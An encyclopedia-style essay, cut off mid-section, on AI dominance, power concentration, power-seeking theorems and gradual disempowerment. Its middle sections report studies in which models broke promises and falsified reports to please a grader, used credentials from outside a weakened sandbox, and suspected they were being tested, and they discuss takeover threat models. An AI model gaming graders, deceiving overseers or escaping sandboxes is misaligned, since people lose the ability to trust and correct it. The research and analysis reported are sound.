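# Hegemony and dominance between humans and advanced AI: how power could concentrate, and whether coexistence designs would prevent it

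## What it means for one form of intelligence to dominate another

Dominance between humans and artificial intelligence (AI), a subject in political philosophy and AI governance, concerns who would hold power over whom if machines matched or exceeded people at most mental work. AI systems might come to rule people, or a few people might use AI systems to rule everyone else. People already rule AI systems, which matters morally if those systems have, or come to have, interests of their own.

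In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, warned that once computers got control, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the machines allowed it. "If we're lucky," he added, "they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023) starts from that remark in *Friendly AI will still be our master* and asks what would be wrong with living as pets if the owners were kind. People answer differently, partly because they mean different things by power, domination and hegemony.

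### Power and domination

Power is the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even when others resist. Stead and Hobbs use this definition, borrowed from the sociologist Max Weber, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. It suits AI because it doesn't require consciousness or malice. A chess program that beats everyone has no power over its opponents, since the result affects nothing outside the game. But a program does exercise power, or gives it to the bank that runs it, if it decides who gets a loan and no clerk can overturn the decision. It may be hard to tell which of the two holds that power.

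Domination is a narrower idea, which the philosopher Philip Pettit developed from republicanism, a tradition that runs from Cicero through the Italian city republics to the American colonists and has no tie to any modern party. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, at will and unchecked, in choices the other is in a position to make, whether or not it ever does so. Pettit writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003) that the subjects of a kindly master are still subjects.

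The usual example of domination with little interference is a slave owner who may legally whip slaves but is easy-going and seldom does. If freedom means only that nobody interferes, these slaves are fairly free, and a slave who learns to read the owner's moods becomes freer by flattering the owner well. Many people find that absurd. The encyclopedia's current *Republicanism* entry pairs this case with a colony that an empire governs by benign neglect. When the colonists win independence, their new government passes more laws than the empire did. On the non-interference view, they have lost freedom. Republicans reply that the colonists have gained freedom because they no longer have a master.

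Whether power counts as domination depends on whether it is arbitrary, and republicans disagree about what that means. On one account, power stops being arbitrary when effective rules that everyone knows reliably constrain it. On another, the people subject to the power must control it themselves. Pettit's example of control is a drinker, Andrea, who gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on a day's notice, however much she pleads. Bob can frustrate Andrea's wishes, but only on her instructions, so he does not dominate her. The two accounts can lead to different conclusions about AI. A machine government that never broke its published rules might be acceptable on the first account, but its power would still be arbitrary on the second if people had no means of changing those rules.

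Critics since William Paley in the eighteenth century have suspected that "non-domination" is only an obscure name for being secure against interference. They ask what a slave has lost if the master is certain to stay kind. Pettit answers that there is more than one way to make interference unlikely, and that the republican remedy is to reduce the master's power, which improving the master's character does not do. Other critics point out that most people value the relation between parents and small children, even though the parents' power is unchecked. Both objections also apply to AI. On Paley's view, an engineer who could guarantee a machine's good conduct would have solved the problem of domination.

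### Hegemony, and "AIgemony"

Hegemony is leadership that others follow partly out of consent, habit or dependence, not just force. The modern sense owes most to Antonio Gramsci, the Italian communist leader whom Mussolini's regime imprisoned in 1926. He wanted to know why economic crises had not toppled the ruling class in Western Europe as they had in Russia. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antonio Gramsci*, he argued in the *Prison Notebooks* that Western states were surrounded by a "sturdy structure of civil society" made up of schools, churches, newspapers and private associations, which spread the rulers' outlook until people took it for common sense. Police and soldiers mattered most when consent failed.

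*Reexaminando la Conceptualización de la Hegemonía de Antonio Gramsci* (Pass, 2019) argues that Gramsci's hegemony rests on material resources and is backed by coercion. Pass calls it a widespread mistake to treat hegemony as rule by persuasion, because this reduces power to the control of ideas. The encyclopedia's account is compatible with Pass's reading, since it quotes Gramsci's phrase "hegemony protected by the armour of coercion". The correction matters for AI because a company or state that people follow willingly may also own the machines they cannot do without.

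Scholars of international relations apply the word "hegemon" to states, whereas Gramsci applied it to a class within a society. Schmidt, in *Hegemony*, finds two recurring ideas in their many definitions: overwhelming material power and the exercise of some form of leadership over others. Their usual example is the United States. A state with a long lead in AI could be a hegemon in this sense while its citizens remained free.

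Bahrami (2025), a design researcher at Lancaster University, has adapted the term to AI under the name "AIgemony". It refers to influence that arises as people and AI systems act on each other, and that gives certain individuals the privilege of shaping "dominant narratives", the simple stories that make an unequal order look natural. The American Dream is Bahrami's example from before AI. Bahrami lists six departures from the older concept:

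- AI makes dominant narratives more sophisticated and more persuasive.
- Deliberate rule by an elite and the diffuse pressure of norms operate together.
- The arrangement needs little theory, ideology or institutional machinery to keep it going.
- Those under it often do not notice, even as their data feeds it.
- It can shift quickly from one target to another.
- The AI has a growing part of its own in what happens.

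The most useful of these points is that an AI system can fit a different story to each person, whereas Gramsci's hegemony had to work through a common sense that a whole public shared. Bahrami also thinks this new form of hegemony is unstable and does not automatically serve the elite, because the same tools help journalists check facts and let marginalized groups answer back.

The paper offers little evidence. It relies on concepts and illustrations, including an August 2024 test in which ChatGPT gave noticeably different answers to matching questions about the right to freedom of two sides in a conflict. The test shows bias in the model's answers, but not that they changed anyone's beliefs. The claim that people fail to notice their own subjection is also hard to test, because both denial and agreement would fit the theory. Bahrami limits the argument to "narrow" AI, built for specific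 tasks, and holds that AI has an "agential quality" but is not an agent in itself. This makes the argument harder to apply to the general-purpose agents of late 2026.

### Three directions of dominance

**AI over humans.** Minsky had this direction in mind, and Sparrow gives it its sharpest philosophical form. Sparrow assumes, for the sake of argument, both an intelligence explosion and successful alignment. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems rapidly improve AI systems, each round speeding up the next, until machines far exceed people in almost every field. Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what the people it serves want. Sparrow contends that such a machine would still dominate humanity, even if it consulted people and carried out their wishes, as a good executive does for a legislature. A government's power is compatible with its citizens' freedom only if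 they can check it, in the last resort by overthrowing it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence.

Sparrow allows that building a machine so that it could never want to harm anyone might preserve human freedom, but doubts that anyone could do it. Sparrow adds that a machine with a permanently fixed idea of human interests might keep that idea after people had changed their minds.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument proves too much. God, as many philosophers conceive of God, is at least as powerful as any machine, and humans could not vote God out of power. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's reasoning should therefore hope that God does not exist. People who would welcome a good God must reject one of Sparrow's premises, and may then find a friendly machine tolerable too. The parallel is rather less persuasive for everyone else. It also depends on the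 ruler being good. God is good by definition in Luck's version, but people would have to make a machine good and verify that they had succeeded.

Some humans could dominate others through AI if power becomes concentrated, meaning that control over decisions that affect everyone shifts into fewer hands, human or artificial. This can happen without soldiers. If a country's ministries, banks and power grid all run on one firm's AI and the country has no other supplier, the firm can dictate terms, and the government may not pass the law that should restrain the firm because it cannot risk a dispute. Stead and Hobbs call such a concentration extreme when AI has enabled one actor or a small group to gain the power, when the result severely disempowers a majority of people, and when the new order sustains itself so well that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. They add that AI-derived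 power does harm only when its holder exercises it against others. Pettit would disagree, because in his view the ministries are unfree as soon as the firm is able to cut them off, even if it never does.

**Humans over AI.** The owner of an AI system can copy it, rewrite its aims or delete it without asking anyone. This counts as domination only if the system has interests or choices that such acts could override. The Technium, a blog on technology and culture, predicts that many people will treat AIs as servants or slaves because they are not human, and will dismiss any signs of self-awareness as mechanical. It objects that mastery is "toxic to us", whatever the machines feel. The republican objection, by contrast, would apply only if the machines were agents. Sparrow sees a deep tension here, because the fixed motives that might keep people free of a superintelligence are also the ones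 that would leave the machine least free.

All three can hold at once. Suppose the owner of the firm above runs its services with thousands of AI agents, and retrains or deletes them at will. The owner rules the agents and, through them, has a hold over the country. If the agents' work then grows so intricate that the owner can no longer follow it, or halt it without ruin, the agents have a hold over both the owner and the country, even while they still obey. Bahrami sketches how this shift could begin when an elite sets AI to protect its privileges and the system, treating the task as an optimisation problem, reaches decisions by its own logic. At that stage it is hard to say whether people or machines are in charge, and arguing over the label may not help much.

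### One power or several, and for how long

A singleton is a single agent or body at the top of the world order that no rival can challenge. Bostrom, who introduced the term, writes in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) that a singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. Examples would include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, and a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else. A singleton therefore does not dominate people by definition, since the citizens of a world republic might control it, unlike the subjects of a dictator.

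One route to a singleton is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals together. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that whether a technology provides such a lead depends on the era, since technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A decisive strategic advantage also requires more than the power to destroy, because a nuclear state can threaten to destroy its enemies without being able to rule them.

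A world is unipolar if it has one top power and multipolar if it has several of comparable strength. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein apply these terms to artificial superintelligences, asking whether one of them will shape the future or many will, through cooperation or conflict. The terms can also apply to states or companies, and the answer can depend on which is counted. If two rival countries both depended on one AI system, the world could be multipolar by a count of countries but unipolar in practice.

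Lock-in is a state of affairs so entrenched that later generations cannot change it. Bad regimes in the past tended to end because rulers died, rivals overtook them, or the people whose work they relied on withdrew it. Stead and Hobbs explain how AI could make each of these endings less likely: values written into machines can outlast their author, a lead in AI can help its holder extend it, and automated labour does not strike. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* treats it as fairly likely that institutions enforced by artificial general intelligence (AI able to do the full range of human mental work) will arise within the lifetimes of people alive today, with effects that could last for an extremely long time.

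### Where AI stands, and where opinions divide

In December 2026 the strongest AI systems work as agents that plan, use tools and operate without supervision, alone or in large teams. They often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, they have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the companies that build them. Methods for aligning and monitoring them remain imperfect. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the most capable public models, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. A few companies also dominate the hardware. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's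 AI computing capacity. Shares like these are a resource for power but not power itself, since governments can still regulate, tax or break up the firms that hold them.

Some writers expect an AI system to seize control. Others think people could lose their influence without a seizure, through gradual disempowerment as AI takes over their roles in the economy, the state and culture. Others fear AI-enabled coups, in which a few people take power illegitimately by relying on AI where they once needed human supporters. Sceptics doubt that AI will bring dominance of any kind. Coexistence frameworks, which are proposals for how humans and advanced AI should share a world over the long run, include a single controlling authority, a balance among many AI systems, shared law with rights for AI, and designs that borrow from ecology. Much of the disagreement is about whether a leader in AI could get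 too far ahead for its rivals to catch up, whether many AI systems would act independently or fail and take sides together, and whether human institutions could keep AI power in check once its holders need far fewer people to cooperate.

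## The view that an AI system could seize control

One fear about advanced AI is that a capable system would take power from people even though nobody built it to do so. The argument is that a system with no hatred of people or desire to rule them might still do this if they were in the way of some other goal.

### From goals to power

The argument begins with agents. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defines an agent roughly as a system with goals and beliefs about the world that does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. Tarsney expects companies to build ever more capable agents because agents can replace human labour.

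Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the idea that a system's intelligence places almost no limit on what its ultimate goal could be. For example, a very intelligent machine's only goal could be to make paperclips. If the thesis is right, we can't assume that a system will value human life or freedom just because it is intelligent.

An AI system's methods might be easier to predict than its goals. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008, and Bostrom in his 2012 paper and 2014 book *Superintelligence*, that certain means are useful for almost any goal, an idea called instrumental convergence. One such means is staying in operation, since a system that has been switched off cannot pursue its goal. Bostrom's list also includes keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own mind, developing technology and acquiring resources. *Instrumental Convergence*,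 a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI systems to drivers, who have different destinations but nearly all need to stop for fuel.

People can switch off or retrain an AI system, and they use energy and materials that it could use. A system able to overpower them would therefore have a reason to do so. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It would often have reason to gather unlimited resources and remove threats. People may be threats, and their bodies are made of matter that the agent could use.

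An AI system with a reason to seize control would not necessarily do so. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines a fuller argument by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith, which has six premises about the period up to 2070: (1) powerful AI agents will become possible and affordable to build; (2) people will have strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some misaligned agents will seek power over people; (5) this problem will grow until humanity has lost all power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

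The argument can fail at any of these points. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that evidence for one step does not automatically support the rest. To judge whether a system could bring about such a catastrophe on its own, they look for capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence, strategic skill and weak safeguards. A program that can prove hard theorems but cannot send an email has only some of these. How large a lead a single system would need, and whether several would act together, are separate questions.

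### The power-seeking theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave a mathematical form to instrumental convergence, which had long been an informal idea. The paper models the world as a finite set of states. An agent moves between states by choosing actions and receives a reward in each state. An optimal agent follows the plan that yields the most reward. The paper analyzes which actions are optimal under most ways of assigning rewards to the states.

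Suppose an agent can go left to one end state, or right to a junction where it can choose among three others. It stays for ever in whichever end state it reaches. If it cares only about its long-run average reward, the brief stop at the junction does not matter, and it will head for the end state with the highest reward.

If the rewards of the four end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each end state has a one-in-four chance of having the highest reward. Three of them lie beyond the junction, so going right is the best move three times in four.

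If the left-hand end state represents shutdown, the agent avoids it three times in four, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving, because shutdown is only one outcome and staying on leaves three. With 99 end states beyond the junction, it would avoid shutdown 99 times in 100.

The theorem does not require the rewards to be drawn independently. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the highest reward beyond the junction. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions on the layout of the world, if one set of long-run outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another, then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller. They apply this result to a position in Pac-Man where going left means immediate death and other directions leave thousands of possible outcomes.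 Under most reward functions, including ones unlike the game's real score, the best long-run plan avoids dying immediately.

They also define power, as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state *s* the formula is

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)].

V\*(*s*) is the total reward that the best plan yields from *s* onwards, and R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, which the agent can no longer affect. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

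Under Turner and colleagues' definition, an agent gains power whenever it keeps more options open, whether or not anyone else is worse off. They conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet formally understand when this would happen. They also caution that trained systems are rarely optimal, that designers try to choose good rewards, and that their theorem does not prove that superintelligent machines will seek power.

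### Objections and replies

Thorstad's main objection is that the argument fails to separate three claims. Power may be useful for many goals. It is a stronger claim that many agents would pursue it, and a much stronger one that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many projects, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. The theorem concerns avoiding shutdown, which would make a dangerous agent harder to stop, but someone still has to show that the agent would be dangerous.

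Thorstad also challenges the counting by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the example above, with ten Dreamland states and three active ones, the agent would choose Dreamland ten times in thirteen. Either adding Dreamland is an easy solution to the whole danger, or a sensible agent would see that the Dreamland states are all much the same. Thorstad finds the second answer more plausible, but it also undermines the original count, since the result then depends on how the modeller happened to divide up the outcomes. A defender can answer that being active in the real world opens up outcomes that differ in ways that matter for many goals. That is a reasonable claim about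 goals and the world, but the theorem does not establish it.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody draws an AI system's goals at random. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street and abhors robbing her. Swapping the two values is easy on paper, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have grown up with them swapped. An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), argues that such theorems assume almost nothing about designers, although designers choose what to reward. It matters less that trained systems aren't optimal. If the agent in the example chose at random among all end states above some threshold of reward, it would, by symmetry, still move right three times in four.

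In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, Sia, has desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and still finds little support for Bostrom's list. Given any two actions available in a one-off decision, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. Gallow does find three biases. Even in a one-off decision, if there are three or more options, Sia is somewhat more likely to pick one that leaves less to chance. The other two biases are towards keeping present desires and towards choices that allow more choices later. None of the three is a general bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources. For example, if Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the delivery.

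Gallow's results look different from Turner's partly because Sia, the agent in Gallow's model, may care about what it does as well as where it ends up. An agent that loves calculating pi might not want to take time off to conquer the world. This is a fair correction to arguments that ignore what an agent gives up to gain power. But Gallow also assumes that we can't infer how much Sia values one possible world from how much it values any other. Most goals we can imagine are more orderly. An agent that wants paperclips would like thousands of similar worlds with many paperclips, and extra resources would help it reach most of them. Gallow's model may therefore understate how often resources are useful.

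Tarsney replies to both critics and tries to defend what is true in the idea. Tarsney's agent also has random goals, and it picks the option with the best expected result, weighing each outcome by its probability. One position gives the agent more power than another if it allows every mixture of outcomes that the other does, and more. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position. If that position widens the agent's range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will take at least a small risk to get it. Survival usually qualifies, since an agent that survives can do nothing and get roughly the same result as if it had been destroyed.

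This only partly supports the prediction that AI agents will seek power. Real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, and Tarsney proves that many options cannot be ranked by power without knowing the agent's goals. The prediction is more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Instrumental convergence may therefore be of little help in predicting what an ordinary office assistant will do, and of more help with a system in a position to take over. Tarsney remains unsure how much weight the argument for catastrophe deserves, because reliable alignment may not be very hard.

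Even an agent that seeks power might stop well short of ruling everyone. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that states seek power without destroying all their competitors, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. A modest concern for people might restrain an AI system in the same way, though people would still live at the system's discretion.

Much therefore depends on what a system learns in training. Thorstad is fairly optimistic, because language models already show a good grasp of morality. OpenAI's GPT-4o, when asked to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. But the refusal shows only that the model could produce the right answer in conversation. Experiments are needed to test whether models act on such answers when they have an incentive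 to do otherwise.

### What trained models do

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The model may learn to pursue the goals its developers intended, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which is called reward-seeking. Both kinds of model behave alike as long as the grader rewards the right things.

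*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell whether a model is reward-seeking. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, generated thousands of false documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, and used them to train two copies of a model on opposite claims. One copy might learn that the grader liked double quotation marks in code while users preferred single ones, and the other would learn the reverse. If each copy then used the quotation marks it believed the grader liked, the model was reward-seeking.

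The team first tried the method on three models, each trained to please one target: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right target, but the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The team then examined four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided increasingly with the grader as training went on, though among the four main sets the rise was clear on two and mixed on the other two. Its choices between users, leadership and an invented European law changed much less.

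In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish the job. Some copies believed that the grader rewarded finishing at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others believed the opposite.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
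|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model's honesty depended heavily on what seemed likely to score well. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report. Training that taught OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its tests had a similar effect, raising its average shift towards the behaviour the grader favoured from 33 to 86 percentage points.

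These results bear directly on Thorstad's optimism. In one published example, the late o3 model recalled that leadership treated broken promises as serious failures, but it reasoned that the grader would want the task done and broke its promise. However, o3 is old by late-2026 standards, the versions tested had no safety training, and breaking a promise about an editing tool is very different from seeking power over humanity. The results are relevant to takeover because a model that behaves well only for the score loses that reason once nobody is scoring it. Højmark and colleagues suggest that, in the extreme, such a model might try to seize control of the scoring itself. They also cite one case in which a model acted to avoid suspicion from anyone who might check its work.

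Anthropic's latest tests are more reassuring. In November 2026 the company rated its new Claude Mythos 5.2 as low risk for unsafe high-stakes behaviour, Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). One test placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain them. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Claude Mythos 5.

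The large drop from 39% to about 3% suggests that greater capability does not inevitably lead to such conduct. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a British government test in which a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A reward-seeking model would behave well when it suspected a test, so a low rate of bad conduct is weaker evidence than it would be from a model that suspected nothing.

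Researchers can also ask models directly what they prefer, but the answers depend on the setting. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five language models choose between two outcomes at a time while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The 50 outcomes included human deaths averted and sums of money. Some concerned AI power, such as an AI gaining 100,000 specialised chips, getting internet access or preventing its own shutdown.

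The broad order of preferences hardly changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the details changed a good deal. Outcomes about AI gaining resources or access moved by an average of 2.7 places between two settings, as did outcomes about the model's own fate. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. It did so in two regions when writing a video script, and in none in the other settings.

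This makes it hard to say that a model has a fixed tendency to seek power. Its answers, whether alarming or comforting, may reflect the essay it was writing. Trhlik and colleagues therefore warn that a safety assurance from one setting may not hold in another. Their study measured hypothetical choices, and none of the models had an actual chance to gain chips or stop a shutdown.

### Christiano's warning

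Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026), the worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

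Christiano's argument avoids the weakest part of the older one because it does not require randomly drawn goals. Well-meaning developers could produce the wrong aim through ordinary training, and the o3 experiments are evidence that this happened in at least one training run. A takeover would also require models that pursue high scores, or something else, over long periods and on a large scale, and that have the access and ability to defeat human resistance. The three-year figure is Christiano's own judgement, and experiments on promises and sandboxes cannot show whether it is right.

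## The view that people could lose power without any takeover

Christiano fears AI systems that turn against the people they work for, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power even if every AI system did roughly what they asked. Companies, governments and individuals would hand over one task after another because machines do the work better or more cheaply, until human wishes had little effect on what happens. Nobody would need to plan this, and many people could enjoy the early stages.

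*Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, sketches how people might lose power without a takeover. A financial firm beats its rivals with AI traders, so the rivals adopt them too. Later, a company's board overrules its AI adviser, and the share price falls because the AI's strategy was better. Government officials find they no longer understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them.

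### Six claims and a premise

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems serve human preferences fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line in two ways: through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and because the systems rely on human labour and thought.
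3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift, people may become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the worst case unable to keep themselves alive.

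The first claim is rather loose. 80,000 Hours points out that the same systems produce wars and pollution, though over the long run people have become richer, more numerous and longer-lived.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which assumes that institutions have served people largely because they needed people. An employer who needs skilled workers has to pay them enough to stay, and a government that needs taxes and soldiers has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and fairly content. Even a dictator needs police officers, who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues think we overlook the influence people have from being needed because we have never seen a society without it.

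That also makes the premise hard to test, and slavery fits it poorly. Plantation owners needed the labour of enslaved people but gave them neither wages nor votes, so being needed seems to help people only when they can withhold what others need.

### The economy: a machine that works for 2 dollars an hour

People now take part in most economic activity as both workers and consumers. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and that about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the harder ones. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know what to calculate. AI may take over the harder tasks as well.

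Suppose a machine can do an hour's worth of bookkeeping as well as a person can for 2 dollars, and employers can rent as many machines as they like. No employer will then pay a bookkeeper more than 2 dollars for the same work.

Economists would point out that the bookkeeper can still find work because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour the machine can do 20 sets of accounts or clean 4 rooms, while the person can do 1 set of accounts or clean 2 rooms. The person is far behind at accounts but only half as fast at cleaning, so the person should clean. However, if the machine costs 2 dollars an hour, it cleans a room for 50 cents, so the person's hour is worth at most 1 dollar. Ten hours of cleaning would then earn at most 10 dollars, too little to live on if food and rent cost 40 dollars a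 day.

The result depends heavily on how many machines there are. If chips or electricity were so scarce that each machine could earn 40 dollars an hour doing accounts, nobody would rent one out as a cleaner for less. A machine-cleaned room would then cost 10 dollars, and the person could charge up to 20 dollars an hour. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) stress that AI grows at the speed of computing, while physical capital and labour do not. If so, the wage ceiling would limit pay for mental work first, and jobs that need physical labour and buildings might pay decently for some time.

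Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise during the first part of the transition, then collapse before machines can do every task. Rising pay in the next few years would therefore not refute their argument, but a theory that fits both rising and falling wages is hard to check in the meantime.

Cheap machines would also make many goods cheaper, so a low wage might buy more than it does now. But AI companies could outbid households for things that machines also need, such as land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but direct a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford necessities.

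### The state: from taxing wages to taxing AI

A government might raise 100 billion dollars a year, 80 billion from taxes on wages and 20 billion from taxes on company profits. An epidemic that cut wages by a tenth would cost it 8 billion. The government would recover part of what it spends on clinics and schools, because healthy and educated workers earn more and pay more tax.

Now suppose AI does most of the work, so that taxes on wages bring in 5 billion and taxes on AI companies' profits bring in 95 billion. The same epidemic costs the treasury half a billion in wage taxes, while a power failure that cuts AI profits by a tenth costs it 9.5 billion. The government now has a strong financial reason to protect power stations, data centres, chip imports and the goodwill of a few large taxpayers. It may still run good schools, but it would need reasons other than tax revenue.

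Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that once AI can do people's work, powerful actors, including companies and governments, lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people. They name this problem after the resource curse, the tendency of some oil-rich states to neglect citizens whose taxes they do not need. Drago had argued in an earlier essay of the same name that such actors would get no return on educating people for jobs. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring beginners first and then to lay off staff at higher and higher levels, which they call "pyramid replacement". They also warn that today's power structures could become fixed, leaving no way for anyone born outside them to rise.

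In Drago and Laine's argument, some people win, at least at first. Kulveit and colleagues think those winners could lose too if they come to depend on systems they can't understand or overrule.

Governments don't always follow their financial incentives, though. Many spend heavily on pensioners, who have mostly stopped working but still vote. The curse would be worse where people had lost their political leverage as well as their economic value, and Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why they might lose that leverage. AI could replace soldiers and police officers who might have refused orders, which would also make deliberate seizures of power easier. And if AI systems draft and interpret laws, those laws may become too complicated for citizens to use or contest without a machine's help.

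### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, for beliefs and customs as well as art and media. They compare ideas to organisms that live in human hosts. Some ideas benefit their hosts, as recipes do, and others exploit them. Ideas that ruined a community tended to disappear with it, but this limit holds only while ideas need people to carry them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of what circulated, an idea could spread widely even if it only harmed people.

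One of their examples is Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from another company, would take on the role after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, and it is an imperfect example because it spread through people who found it fascinating. But it shows that a character nobody designed can persist from one AI system to another.

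People may be drawn to AI more strongly in private life than in politics. Few people have friends with unlimited patience, but AI can offer everyone something close to it. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI could produce new kinds of manipulation faster than people learn to recognise the old ones, since societies took decades to grow wary of spam and online propaganda.

Human culture might flourish in some ways while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce much remarkable art today but remain marginal within states that others run.

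### How one loss speeds the next

Each of these losses takes away something that people could have used to resist the others. Workers who lose their wages have less money for political campaigns and can no longer put pressure on employers by striking. The companies that replaced them can spend more on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. If they win looser rules, they can automate more and earn more. People who get their news and advice from AI systems may also find it harder to agree on what has gone wrong.

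The obvious remedies can create new problems. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls this "shifting the burden". If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people have enough to live on, but they depend on a government that no longer needs them. If the state polices AI-made culture to protect citizens from manipulation, it gains power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control over the state makes it easier for a manipulated public to push it into bad decisions.

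*Position* (2026), which argues for a "token tax" on AI, accepts that governments living on AI revenue would have less reason to care for their citizens. It concludes that governments should pass such taxes now, while they still have an incentive to. That seems sensible, since people with a legal claim to an income have more leverage than people without one. But a later government could repeal the tax or keep the money, and by then the public might have little power to stop it.

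Competition between countries adds to the pressure, because a country that keeps people in charge of its economy and army may fall behind one that doesn't. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps unless many countries adopt them together. They also write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Does competition breed selfish machines?

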